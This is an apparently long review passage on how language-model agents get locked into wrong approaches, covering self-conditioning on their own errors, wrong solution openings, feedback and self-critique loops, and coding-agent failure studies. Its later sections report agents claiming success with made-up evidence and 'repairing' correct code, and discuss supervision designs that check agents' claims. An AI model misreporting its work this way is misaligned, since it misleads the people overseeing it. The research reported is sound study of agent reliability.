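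Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the experimenters replaced the model's real answers with an artificial history, chose what share of those answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as they add errors must come from the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

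Both the length of the history and the errors in it could reduce accuracy. Small models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when the history had no errors. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

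The models in this experiment had a correct plan and made mistakes in carrying it out, so self-conditioning differs from lock-in. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to lock-in. Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, had to number the records in a ledger, and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited the model's earlier output so that one number was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number. It correctly added one each time, so these steps would have counted as correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. In another 20 runs, Serval put the true count before every later message, and the model returned to it within two steps.

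#### Hiding the errors and checking for them

Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was a sliding window that shows the model only its most recent turns. With Gemma 3 12B, a smaller window kept the model accurate for longer. A sliding window works well for a running total because the model needs only the last total and the next word, but an agent fixing a bug may need to know what it tried ten steps ago.

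The other remedy was self-checking, in which the prompt told the model to check its last total before each new word and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks added so much text that the context filled up sooner and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

#### Why reasoning models escaped

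Those Qwen3 models hardly needed the remedy. They are reasoning models, trained with rewards to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. These models also see only their short answers from earlier turns, not their reasoning, so each turn is a fairly independent attempt. The experiments don't settle which reason matters more. Ordinary models prompted to reason were still prone to self-conditioning, and they stopped reasoning altogether when the researchers deleted the old reasoning from their history.

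The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models could probably ignore those answers because the earlier words were still in the context, so the models could add up the whole list again. An agent can't ignore its earlier patches in the same way, because they have changed the files it is working on.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures resemble it on GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants, 33% on the simulated store WebShop and 48% on the simulated household ALFWorld. These figures come from reading descriptions of the failures, without comparing them to runs that lacked the earlier errors, so some agents may have repeated a mistake because they didn't know what else to do.

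### Whether a wrong start closes the way back

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the more of a wrong solution a small reasoning model was given to continue, the less often it reached the right answer. They took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and kept the first 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words). The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, then continued each opening 16 times.

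Wen and colleagues call this Tunnel Vision and think that the model's first tokens commit it irreversibly to one line of thought. Their experiment doesn't establish that. All the openings came from failed solutions, which are more common on hard problems, so the difficulty of the problems could explain the low accuracy. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the decline with length, if they used the same problems at every length. But the only comparison was with no opening, and they reported no test with equally long openings from correct solutions.

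A further difficulty arises even with a single problem. Suppose a model starts half of its attempts with method A, which works 80% of the time, and half with method B, which works 20% of the time. From scratch, it succeeds in 50% of attempts. Four out of five failed attempts start with B, so if the model continues from the openings of failed attempts, it succeeds in 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of cases.

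More generally, let V₀ be the success rate from scratch and V the success rate from a particular opening. If the same model continues the openings with the same settings, then

average V over failed attempts = V₀ − Var(V) / (1 − V₀)

where Var(V) is the variance of V across all the openings that the model produces. In the example this gives 0.50 − 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.32. The result is below V₀ unless every opening is equally promising, and it reaches zero once the opening includes the wrong final answer. Some decline was therefore bound to appear. The useful question is how early it comes, because an early drop means that the opening largely decides the outcome.

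#### How early the drop comes

Later experiments disagree about this. *Re²* (2026) compares continuing a wrong solution with solving the same problem from scratch, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the results. For most wrong solutions, continuing from the first 20% was enough to cause a significant drop in accuracy. In the examples in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B did well on AIME 2026 problems when it continued from early in a failed solution. When it continued from later points, its success rate fell sharply and stayed low, which looks more like the effect of one wrong step than of a mistake in the first few words.

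Some wrong turns are also reversible. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models went back to the last valid step before an error and tried several new continuations. Some of these reached the right answer, but on other problems the model kept failing. Recovery is harder when the model continues from after the error. In an example from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the model is given the first three quarters of a wrong solution and continues with much the same wrong reasoning.

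Inserting an error deliberately is a cleaner test than using the opening of a failed attempt. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) added one mistake to the start of a solution and trained Qwen3-4B to finish the problem correctly. The trained model solved 24% of problems with a flawed start, compared with 19% for a version without this training. This kind of training can therefore improve recovery, but the model still failed on most of these problems.

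*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also trains models on wrong openings. To compare how well models recover from them, it uses 131 questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so each model was capable of finding the answer. Wen and colleagues' test did not ensure this.

Qwen3-4B is larger than Wen and colleagues' model but still small. Companies usually hide the full reasoning of their leading models, so outsiders can't easily cut it off and restart it.

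#### ParaThinker's remedy

To address this problem, Wen and colleagues trained a model, ParaThinker, to write up to eight lines of reasoning at once. Each line starts with a different marker, and the model writes it without access to the others. When one line finishes, they all stop, and the model uses them together to write a single answer. Generating 16 lines takes less than twice as long as generating one, because the computer can work on them at the same time.

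The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 for two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. In majority voting, the most common answer from a model's separate attempts is the final answer.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 32,000 tokens | 28.3% | 55.5% |
| One attempt, up to 128,000 tokens | 27.4% | 52.7% |
| Majority vote of eight attempts | 41.0% | 68.8% |
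| ParaThinker with eight lines | 48.1% | 68.8% |

Starting again improved results, but letting a single attempt run longer did not. ParaThinker beat majority voting with the smaller model but only equalled it with the larger one, so much of the benefit comes from having separate attempts. These results fit Tunnel Vision but don't prove it, because voting also evens out random mistakes and would help even a model that never got stuck.

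Wen and colleagues also put eight separate attempts into the context of the ordinary 1.5B model and asked it for one answer. Its accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 26.1% for a single attempt of the same maximum length. They attribute the lower accuracy to the length of the combined text. Self-conditioning might also have contributed, since most of the attempts would have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

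#### Training can remove routes in advance

A model may have few alternatives even before it writes anything. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models to find a path through a network. The models first had to choose between two branches, with no immediate sign of which one led to the target. The training examples showed only the successful path.

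As training continued, the models found the right path more often on a single try, but became less likely to find it at least once in many tries. They also became almost as confident when they chose the wrong branch as when they chose the right one. The problem disappeared when the training examples started at the target and worked backwards, which left no choice to make. Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost solutions by making the models begin their answers in different ways, which showed that training had made those solutions unlikely but had not erased them.

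### What holds for recent reasoning models

Models that reason before answering can also be less likely to change an answer when they can see it. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, changed its answer in 18.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden. They could not measure its confidence because OpenAI doesn't release the model's probabilities.

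A model can also persist in an approach because of the prior discussed earlier, even without the influence of its past output. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models first answered a question directly and then solved it with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, they often reached the same wrong answer by reasoning. They favored that answer before writing any reasoning, so this result can't show that rereading their own words strengthened the preference.

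The evidence on errors is mixed. Qwen3's reasoning models ignored a history of wrong totals, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, did worse when its context contained a wrong answer. Nam and colleagues tested it, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 43 geometry problems, with and without a wrong answer presented as the model's own earlier response. All three models did worse with the wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 37% on average. Because the problems were the same, their difficulty can't explain the drop. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens, however, and it might have recovered with more.

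They also found that a correct earlier answer can reduce variety. They gave the models working programs that used an unusual method and asked for a solution 50 times. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 27 different programs without the example. When the example appeared as its own answer in five earlier turns, it produced the same program all 50 times. The effect was inconsistent, and on one of the five problems Claude's programs became more varied. The count also treats two programs as different if only their wording differs, so it overstates how many methods the model used without the example.

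Having fewer ways to return from a wrong approach is the effect with the most direct evidence in reasoning models, but that evidence comes from small models, which do sometimes recover. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but they recovered from only 23% of failures on one set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the chat models recovered more often.

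A long context can make recovery harder even if it contains no mistakes. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra text in the context made reasoning models check their work less often. Adding the instruction "Wait, let's check everything again" improved their answers, but it helped more after the experimenters removed the extra text.

#### A clean history with the mistake still in place

The experiments described so far change what a model reads about its past, but an agent's mistakes also change the work itself. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The task was to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entries. They stopped 319 runs by other models after a wrong entry, then had one of the two models take over with a history that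 presented the earlier actions as its own.

With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. These entries usually included the one with the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues then edited the history to show the agent making the correct entry, but left the wrong one in the plan. Accuracy fell to 44%, even though the right answer was now in the context. The models may have treated the entry as finished and not returned to it, but this explains at most part of the drop, because most of the loss was on other entries.

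Removing an error from an agent's history to fix self-conditioning may also remove the agent's only sign that something needs repair, if the error is still in the files. In the experiment, the agent did better when the mistake stayed in the history with a note that identified it and gave the correct entry. Accuracy was 66% with that note, compared with 51% for a note of the same length that contained no useful information.

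## When feedback corrects a plan and when it only repairs details

Most feedback contains less information than the note in that experiment. To correct a plan, an agent has to learn that something failed, where the cause lies, and whether the whole approach is wrong or only a detail. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. It has no separate category for an approach that needs replacing, which is the case that matters for lock-in.

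### What an error message leaves out

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to find the deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. The agent found a menu of parks, tried to choose Great Escape, and got a message that it could not select the option. It clicked on the menu and tried to choose the park again, got the same message, and then repeated those two steps.

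The message correctly reported that the step had failed, but not why. The menu might have listed the park under another name or needed a different kind of click. The message also mentioned only the menu, so it didn't suggest trying an approach without it. The human plan was to go to the park's own page and open its ticket store.

Error messages can also point to the wrong place, because they show where a program stopped. Suppose that in the invoice example, `orders.py` saved some orders without a date. The program would crash on the line in `invoice.py` that prints the date, and the message would correctly identify that line. An agent could make the error disappear by printing a blank, but the orders would still have no dates.

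*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of faulty repairs by language models, describes a real bug in which a program failed to copy an empty data series because its copying routine received an impossible range. The developers replaced the routine with a proper copy of the object and its data. The model kept the routine and added a special case for empty series, which may clear the error without making copying work as intended. Across the study's models and tasks, the most common fault was misidentifying the cause, followed by choosing the wrong repair strategy.

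More explicit feedback helps some models more than others. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), models wrote prose explanations of another program's predictions and then revised them. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 14 explanations were still wrong by the second round when an evaluator only reported errors, and five were when a critic also explained how to fix them. The study attributes ten of the 14 to unclear feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had less need for the critic's explanations, apparently because they could work out the correction from the original data.

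Models also differ in what they do when a tool call plainly fails. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave 12 models 300 situations in which a tool returned an error and another tool could do the same job. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in 44% and called the broken tool again in 24%. A single retry can be sensible, since some failures are temporary. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that seeing a call fail usually made models with up to 1.7 billion parameters more likely to repeat it, relative to the correct call. The same happened when models repaired programs using real Python error messages. Most agents in use today run on far larger models.

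### How much an approval is worth

A reviewer's approval is feedback too, and an agent can easily give it too much weight. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 90% of right plans and 60% of wrong ones. After one approval, the chance that the plan is right is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 = 69%

Three approvals from independent reviewers would raise it to

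(0.6 × 0.9³) / (0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.6³) = 84%

If one reviewer repeats a judgement three times, the second and third approvals add no evidence, because they would have followed the first whether the plan was right or wrong. The chance that the plan is right is still 69%, and an agent that counts them as three separate approvals is overconfident by about 14 percentage points.

A rejection from this reviewer is much stronger evidence than an approval. It lowers the chance that the plan is right from 60% to 27%, because the reviewer rarely rejects a right plan.

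Another problem is that refinement loops usually stop at the first approval. Suppose a program submits the same plan for up to three independent reviews and records only that one of them approved it. With three chances, a wrong plan is approved 94% of the time, and a right plan almost always is. The recorded approval therefore raises the chance that the plan is right from 60% to only 62%.

### Where refinement works

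The best results for refinement come from formal planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 480 problems from eight kinds of puzzle. A checking program called VAL replays each plan from the start and finds the first impossible action, or any goal that the plan leaves unmet. A second program works out whether the plan failed because no earlier action provides what this one needs, because the action that provides it comes too late, or because another action undoes it. If a plan stacks a block before picking it up, for example, the feedback identifies both actions and their wrong order. The model then inserts, removes, replaces or moves a few actions.

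The share of solved problems rose from 81.67% to 85.21%, 88.33% and then 90.83% over three rounds. The model solved 17, 15 and 12 more problems in these rounds, in total half of the 88 it had failed at first. The loop could not damage a correct plan because revision stopped once VAL accepted it.

The feedback doesn't fully explain this result, because Liu and colleagues had also trained the revising model on plans with these kinds of faults. But without a checker, the untrained version of the same model gained little from criticising and revising its own plans. It solved 34.79% of the problems that way, compared with 32.92% in a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning. Taking a majority vote among three separate attempts worked better than self-review, solving 45.83%.

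Liu and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite the whole plan after each round of feedback. This gained more than local repair in the first round, but by the third round local repair was ahead by nine problems. That makes sense if most of the plans were nearly right. Every move in Blocksworld can also be undone, so the model can turn even a bad start into a valid plan by adding enough moves. The first condition for lock-in, that no amount of refinement will solve the task, therefore never holds there. These results are good evidence that feedback repairs details, but little evidence on whether it can get an agent to abandon a wrong approach.

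#### Self-critique that follows rules

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues got large gains without an outside checker. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, then judged it in response to a second prompt. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again, up to ten times, with the old plan and the criticism in its context. The researchers also ran the loop with VAL as the judge to see what a perfect critic would achieve.

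| Task | First plan | Self-critique | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package delivery | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package delivery, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Grid of locked rooms, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Self-critique achieved 86% of the perfect checker's gain on problems with three to five blocks, but less than a third of it on the hard grid problems.

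Much depended on the checking instructions in the prompt. The full prompt included the rules of the puzzle and instructions to look up the conditions for each action, check that they held, and write down the resulting state. On a separate set of 1,000 Blocksworld problems, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. The researchers then removed the rules, the three-part procedure and the instruction to verify every action, one after another, and final accuracy fell to 74.4%, 64.0% and 57.5%. The weakest prompt still included an instruction to evaluate the plan carefully, but the loop lasted about 1.7 rounds on average instead of three, probably because the model approved wrong plans sooner.

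This kind of self-critique is close to running a checking program by hand, because the model judges the plan by the rules of the puzzle rather than by its own sense that the plan looks good. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that reflection is reliable only when it is tied to signals from outside the model, because the same system produces the error and looks for it. The Blocksworld result suggests that this claim is too strong, since a model can usefully check its own work if the task has exact rules and the model follows them.

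The critic's most common mistake was approving a wrong plan, and it very rarely rejected a right one. When Bohnet and colleagues required two reviews by the same model to agree before accepting a plan, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 84.5%. Using five votes gave about the same accuracy, 84.6%. A second review by the same model can therefore improve accuracy, at least when the mistakes are partly random. The models in these experiments date from October 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

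#### Feedback that a model can't use

Exact feedback doesn't help a model that can't act on it. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o up to five rounds of feedback from a checking program, and its success on Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. When they replaced words such as "pick up" with arbitrary symbols, leaving the puzzle's logic unchanged, GPT-4o's success rose only from 0% to 3.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, went from 43.3% to 65.5% on this disguised version. The paper elsewhere gives GPT-4o's starting score on ordinary Blocksworld as 53.3%, so the size of its gain there is uncertain. However, the contrast with the disguised version is too large for this to matter.

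#### Asking whether to keep the plan

Aghzal and colleagues come closest to testing a change of approach, using 104 tasks on live websites. When an agent failed to complete a step after several tries, it was prompted to say whether the original plan was still salvageable. If it said yes, it planned the remaining steps; otherwise, it wrote a new plan from scratch.

One such round made GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, substantially more successful, but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. The new plans were less like human ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps that were matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. But the agent completed more of the steps in its new plans, probably because it had now seen the website and could plan around what was possible there.

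Replanning also gave the agent a second try, which could account for some of the improvement. A better plan helps less if the agent can't carry it out. Even with human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, and about a third of its actions had no effect on the page.

### When revision damages correct work

A loop without a reliable checker also revises work that was already right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured this in 29 open-weight models, which answered questions and then reconsidered their answers with no new information. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and H the share of right answers that it breaks, then

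change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of its arithmetic answers right before revision. Revision fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers (R) and broke 19.1% of the right ones (H), raising accuracy by 25.5 points. A model with the same R and H that started at 80% would lose about eight points, because it would have far more right answers to break. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of A = R / (R + H), which is about 65% here.

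When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, a reading test, it fixed 35.0% of its errors and broke only 5.4% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89%, with far more right answers to break than errors to fix. Revision reduced accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, ten of 28 on arithmetic and nine of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful requests to switch added more harm than benefit.

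Other results are more favourable to self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found average gains on every test. Revision turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on SAT questions, but up to 13.25% on two much harder tests. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that looked for the faulty step in their own reasoning fixed 10.8% of their wrong answers and broke 3.9% of their right ones. By Zhang's formula, this raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 73%.

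Better models get more answers right on the first try, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that their remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix. If so, self-critique without new information may become less useful as models improve.

The models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* also got worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. Some of this is probably a selection effect, because the right answers a model recognises leave the loop early and the ones it mistakes for wrong remain.

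#### Repairing programs that work

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) describes an experiment in which two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched for bugs in 800 short programs, some correct and some buggy. Each model read a program, changed whatever it thought was wrong, and then repeated the process on the new version for up to 100 rounds. It got no test results and could not see its earlier changes.

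Both models kept finding bugs in correct programs. When Gemini started from a correct program and made one small edit at a time, each round broke a correct version 29.3% of the time and repaired an incorrect one 6.2% of the time. Repair was more frequent than damage in only one of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, starting point and randomness setting. In that combination, Gemini started from an incorrect program, rewrote whole programs instead of making small edits, and always chose its most likely output.

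In some runs, the model kept adding and removing the same change without ever settling, and a few of these cycles alternated between a correct program and a broken one. A record of earlier edits would have revealed the cycle, which is one reason to let an agent see its history.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that corresponds to its belief that a program has a bug. When they weakened this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs and fixed no incorrect ones. Making the model more or less likely to edit therefore trades breaking correct programs against leaving bugs in place. To reduce both mistakes, the model needs better information about which programs are broken, which tests can provide.

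These experiments removed most of the feedback that a coding agent normally has, so they can't show how often current agents damage working code. Tests also miss some kinds of damage. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines repairs that pass all the tests but rewrite far more code than the bug required.

### When the critic shares the premise

Sun and colleagues compared self-critique with a separate critic, both when the model wrote a complete plan before acting and when it chose the next step or steps after seeing what had happened so far. The model and the separate critic both critiqued plans using a list of common planning errors. These are the results for the largest and smallest of three models from the InternVL family.

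| Model and task | First plan | After self-critique | After a separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, complete plan | 22.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| Large model, next steps | 79.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| Small model, complete plan | 9.3% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| Small model, next steps | 60.0% | 43.3% | 68.0% |

Self-critique helped where the first plans were mostly wrong and hurt where they were mostly right, as Zhang's formula would predict. The separate critic did better than self-critique in every row. It never lowered accuracy for the six models that Sun and colleagues tested, with or without the list of errors.

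A separate critic does better, possibly because it is more capable or because it avoids the choice-supportive bias described earlier. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when these were presented as someone else's. The paper therefore recommends moving the review to a new session, where the work no longer looks like the reviewer's own.

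But a reviewer in a new session still isn't independent if it receives the agent's explanation along with the work. Suppose the agent with the invoice bug asks another model whether its time-zone correction in `invoice.py` is right. The reviewer reads the patch, finds that it converts time zones properly, and approves it. Its answer is correct, but it never checked whether the bug is in that file. A second reviewer given the same summary would probably approve the patch too, so counting the two approvals as independent would repeat the mistake in the 84% calculation.

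*Let It Go*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a related failure called narrative lock-in, in which an agent forms a fluent, consistent explanation of its situation and treats it as fact. The explanation then affects how the agent interprets new evidence and what it does next. Critics, reflection and even user corrections often fail to change the explanation, according to the paper, because they may start from the same false premise. For example, a user who replies that the date is still wrong gives the agent no reason to doubt that the invoice code is the cause.

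The paper describes attempts to trigger this failure in four models across eight kinds of task, and reports that it is reproducible. Its remedy, Nexus, separates supervision from the work. One component logs what the agent did, another tracks the state of the task independently of the agent's account, and a third intervenes when the agent's claims don't match the evidence. Preliminary results suggest that agents then spend less time on wrong paths and recover more often. Narrative lock-in is defined by a false belief, so it can occur even when no better approach is available.

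A plan that a critic approves can still fail. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro criticise GPT-4o's plans for 200 simulated tasks in τ²-bench, a test of agents that talk to users and use tools. After revision, the share of plans judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but when GPT-4o carried the plans out, its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Some of the difference must come from execution, but revision may also do more to satisfy the critic than to solve the task.

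### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether feedback can correct a plan depends first on the task. Refinement works best when small changes can turn a wrong plan into a right one and exact rules determine whether each step is possible. On such tasks, a reliable checker keeps the loop from undoing correct work or stopping while the plan is still wrong. If the checker also identifies the faulty step, as Liu and colleagues' did, the model can repair that step without changing the rest.

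None of this guarantees that an agent will leave a wrong approach. The test in the invoice example was reliable, and it would have kept rejecting patches to `invoice.py` indefinitely. A critic could help by checking whether the fault is in that file at all, but it would need the test output and the original task, not just the agent's account of them.

The agent could also draw the conclusion itself. Suppose it starts out 60% sure that the fault is in `invoice.py`, and that each patch there would have an even chance of working if it were right. After three failures, the probability has fallen to

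(0.6 × 0.5³) / (0.6 × 0.5³ + 0.4) = 16%

This treats the patches as three independent attempts. If they all rest on the same misunderstanding of the invoice code, the failures are weaker evidence against the diagnosis. Still, a test that reports only pass or fail can provide strong evidence against a diagnosis if the agent considers the failures together. If the agent attributes each failure to the latest patch, it can remain 60% confident in its diagnosis no matter how many patches fail.

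## How coding agents keep building on a wrong diagnosis

In real runs, an agent often sees no clear sign of failure until it has built a lot on a wrong diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues followed coding agents from their first serious error to the end of the run. The agents typed commands into a terminal to complete tasks from Terminal-Bench, such as building a website in a code repository or setting up a shared folder. Automatic tests check only the final state of the computer, so a good attempt that fails earns no credit.

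Zhao and colleagues combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three agent frameworks, the programs that run a model's commands and return the results. On the 89 tasks they kept, 1,184 of the 1,794 complete runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, then two people read each run's full record and decided the final labels.

### Three points in a failed run

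In failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point where the agent could no longer recover at step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so step 7 was about a quarter of the way through a run of typical length.

The difference between the medians, steps 7 and 12, overstates how long agents usually had to recover, because it isn't the median of the gaps in individual runs. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in each run and found a median of one step. In 39% of failed runs, the agent lost the chance to recover at the same step as the error, while in 20% it had more than ten steps to recover.

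In one of their examples, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success, but it was still in its starting folder, `/app`. (If the search found nothing, the command would have left the agent where it was, also without printing anything.) At step 6, it tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and started on the site. For the next 16 steps, it wrote pages in `/app` without an error. At step 23, it tried to record its work, and Git returned an error because `/app` was not a repository.

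Zhao and colleagues label the run unrecoverable after step 6, although nothing irreversible happened there. The agent could have checked its location with one short command at any time, and even at step 23 it could probably have moved the finished pages. The label is a judgement made in hindsight. It means that the readers saw no correct recovery after that step, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether one was possible.

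Such runs are hard to catch early. Zhao and colleagues showed another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of a run and asked whether it was already too late for the agent to recover. When the model flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also knew the requirements. It rarely flagged a run while the agent could still recover. An attentive outside reader would often have seen nothing wrong at the time, so the agent may not have had much to notice either.

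### A belief that the output contradicted

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to agents misusing information available to them, 32.8% to missing knowledge or ability, and 9.4% mainly to obstacles in the environment. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Only 4.1% began with an agent ignoring evidence against what it believed. Wrong diagnoses seem to start mostly because agents don't check their assumptions. If agents ignore contrary evidence, they usually seem to do so later.

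Another of their examples has both stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set who could use it. It started its first command with `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's rights, and got an error that `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it didn't have those rights. It then ran a command that would create the folder and, only if that worked, use `sudo` to add a group of users. The same error came back, which means that the first half of the command had worked and the folder now existed.

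The agent then wrote that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared`. It tried another location, then built the folder inside its own home directory. It spent several steps there setting the folder's owner, group and access rules. Its last check showed the rules in place and the administrator's account as the owner. The agent had been working as the administrator all along, and its only real mistake was where it put the folder.

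### What agents do after the run is lost

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did in its wasted steps, which are all the steps after the point of recovery had passed.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
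| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem detected that something had failed, but they tried a series of plausible repairs that all addressed the wrong cause, as in the invoice example. Their runs, together with those of agents that repeated the same approach, account for 39% of failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps.

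Made-up evidence was more common than the table shows, because it also appeared in runs where the agent mostly did something else. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, and in 84% of these it began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. So an agent's report of success is least reliable in the runs that most need outside checking.

### Successful runs contain errors too

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The difference may reflect debugging decay, the tendency of repeated repairs to become less effective, but it could also arise because harder errors take longer to repair and agents fail to fix them more often.

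Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Among runs with these signals, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs.

Part of this difference comes from how responses were counted. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came before the point after which the agent could no longer recover. The median for that point was step 12, but the median first signal came at step 16, so many failed runs gave the agent no signal to respond to in time. In successful runs, a response at any step counted. A good response also tends to turn a failing run into a successful one, so the run is then counted among the successes. Agents in failed runs probably do respond less, but the true difference is likely to be smaller than the gap between 92% and 37%.

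All seven models date from 2025, and none of the 21 combinations of model and framework passed more than 45% of the tasks. Current agents would fail less often, and their remaining failures might have different causes.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

A reader who marks the decisive error in a failed run has to guess what would have happened otherwise. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this by repeatedly rerunning the agent from a given step. They restored the computer to its exact state after that step, gave the agent the same history, and let it continue with fresh randomness. The share of continuations that solved the task estimates the prefix value, which is the agent's chance of success from that step.

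If Vₜ is the chance of success after step t of a run that fails at step T, then V_T = 0 and

(V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T) = V₀

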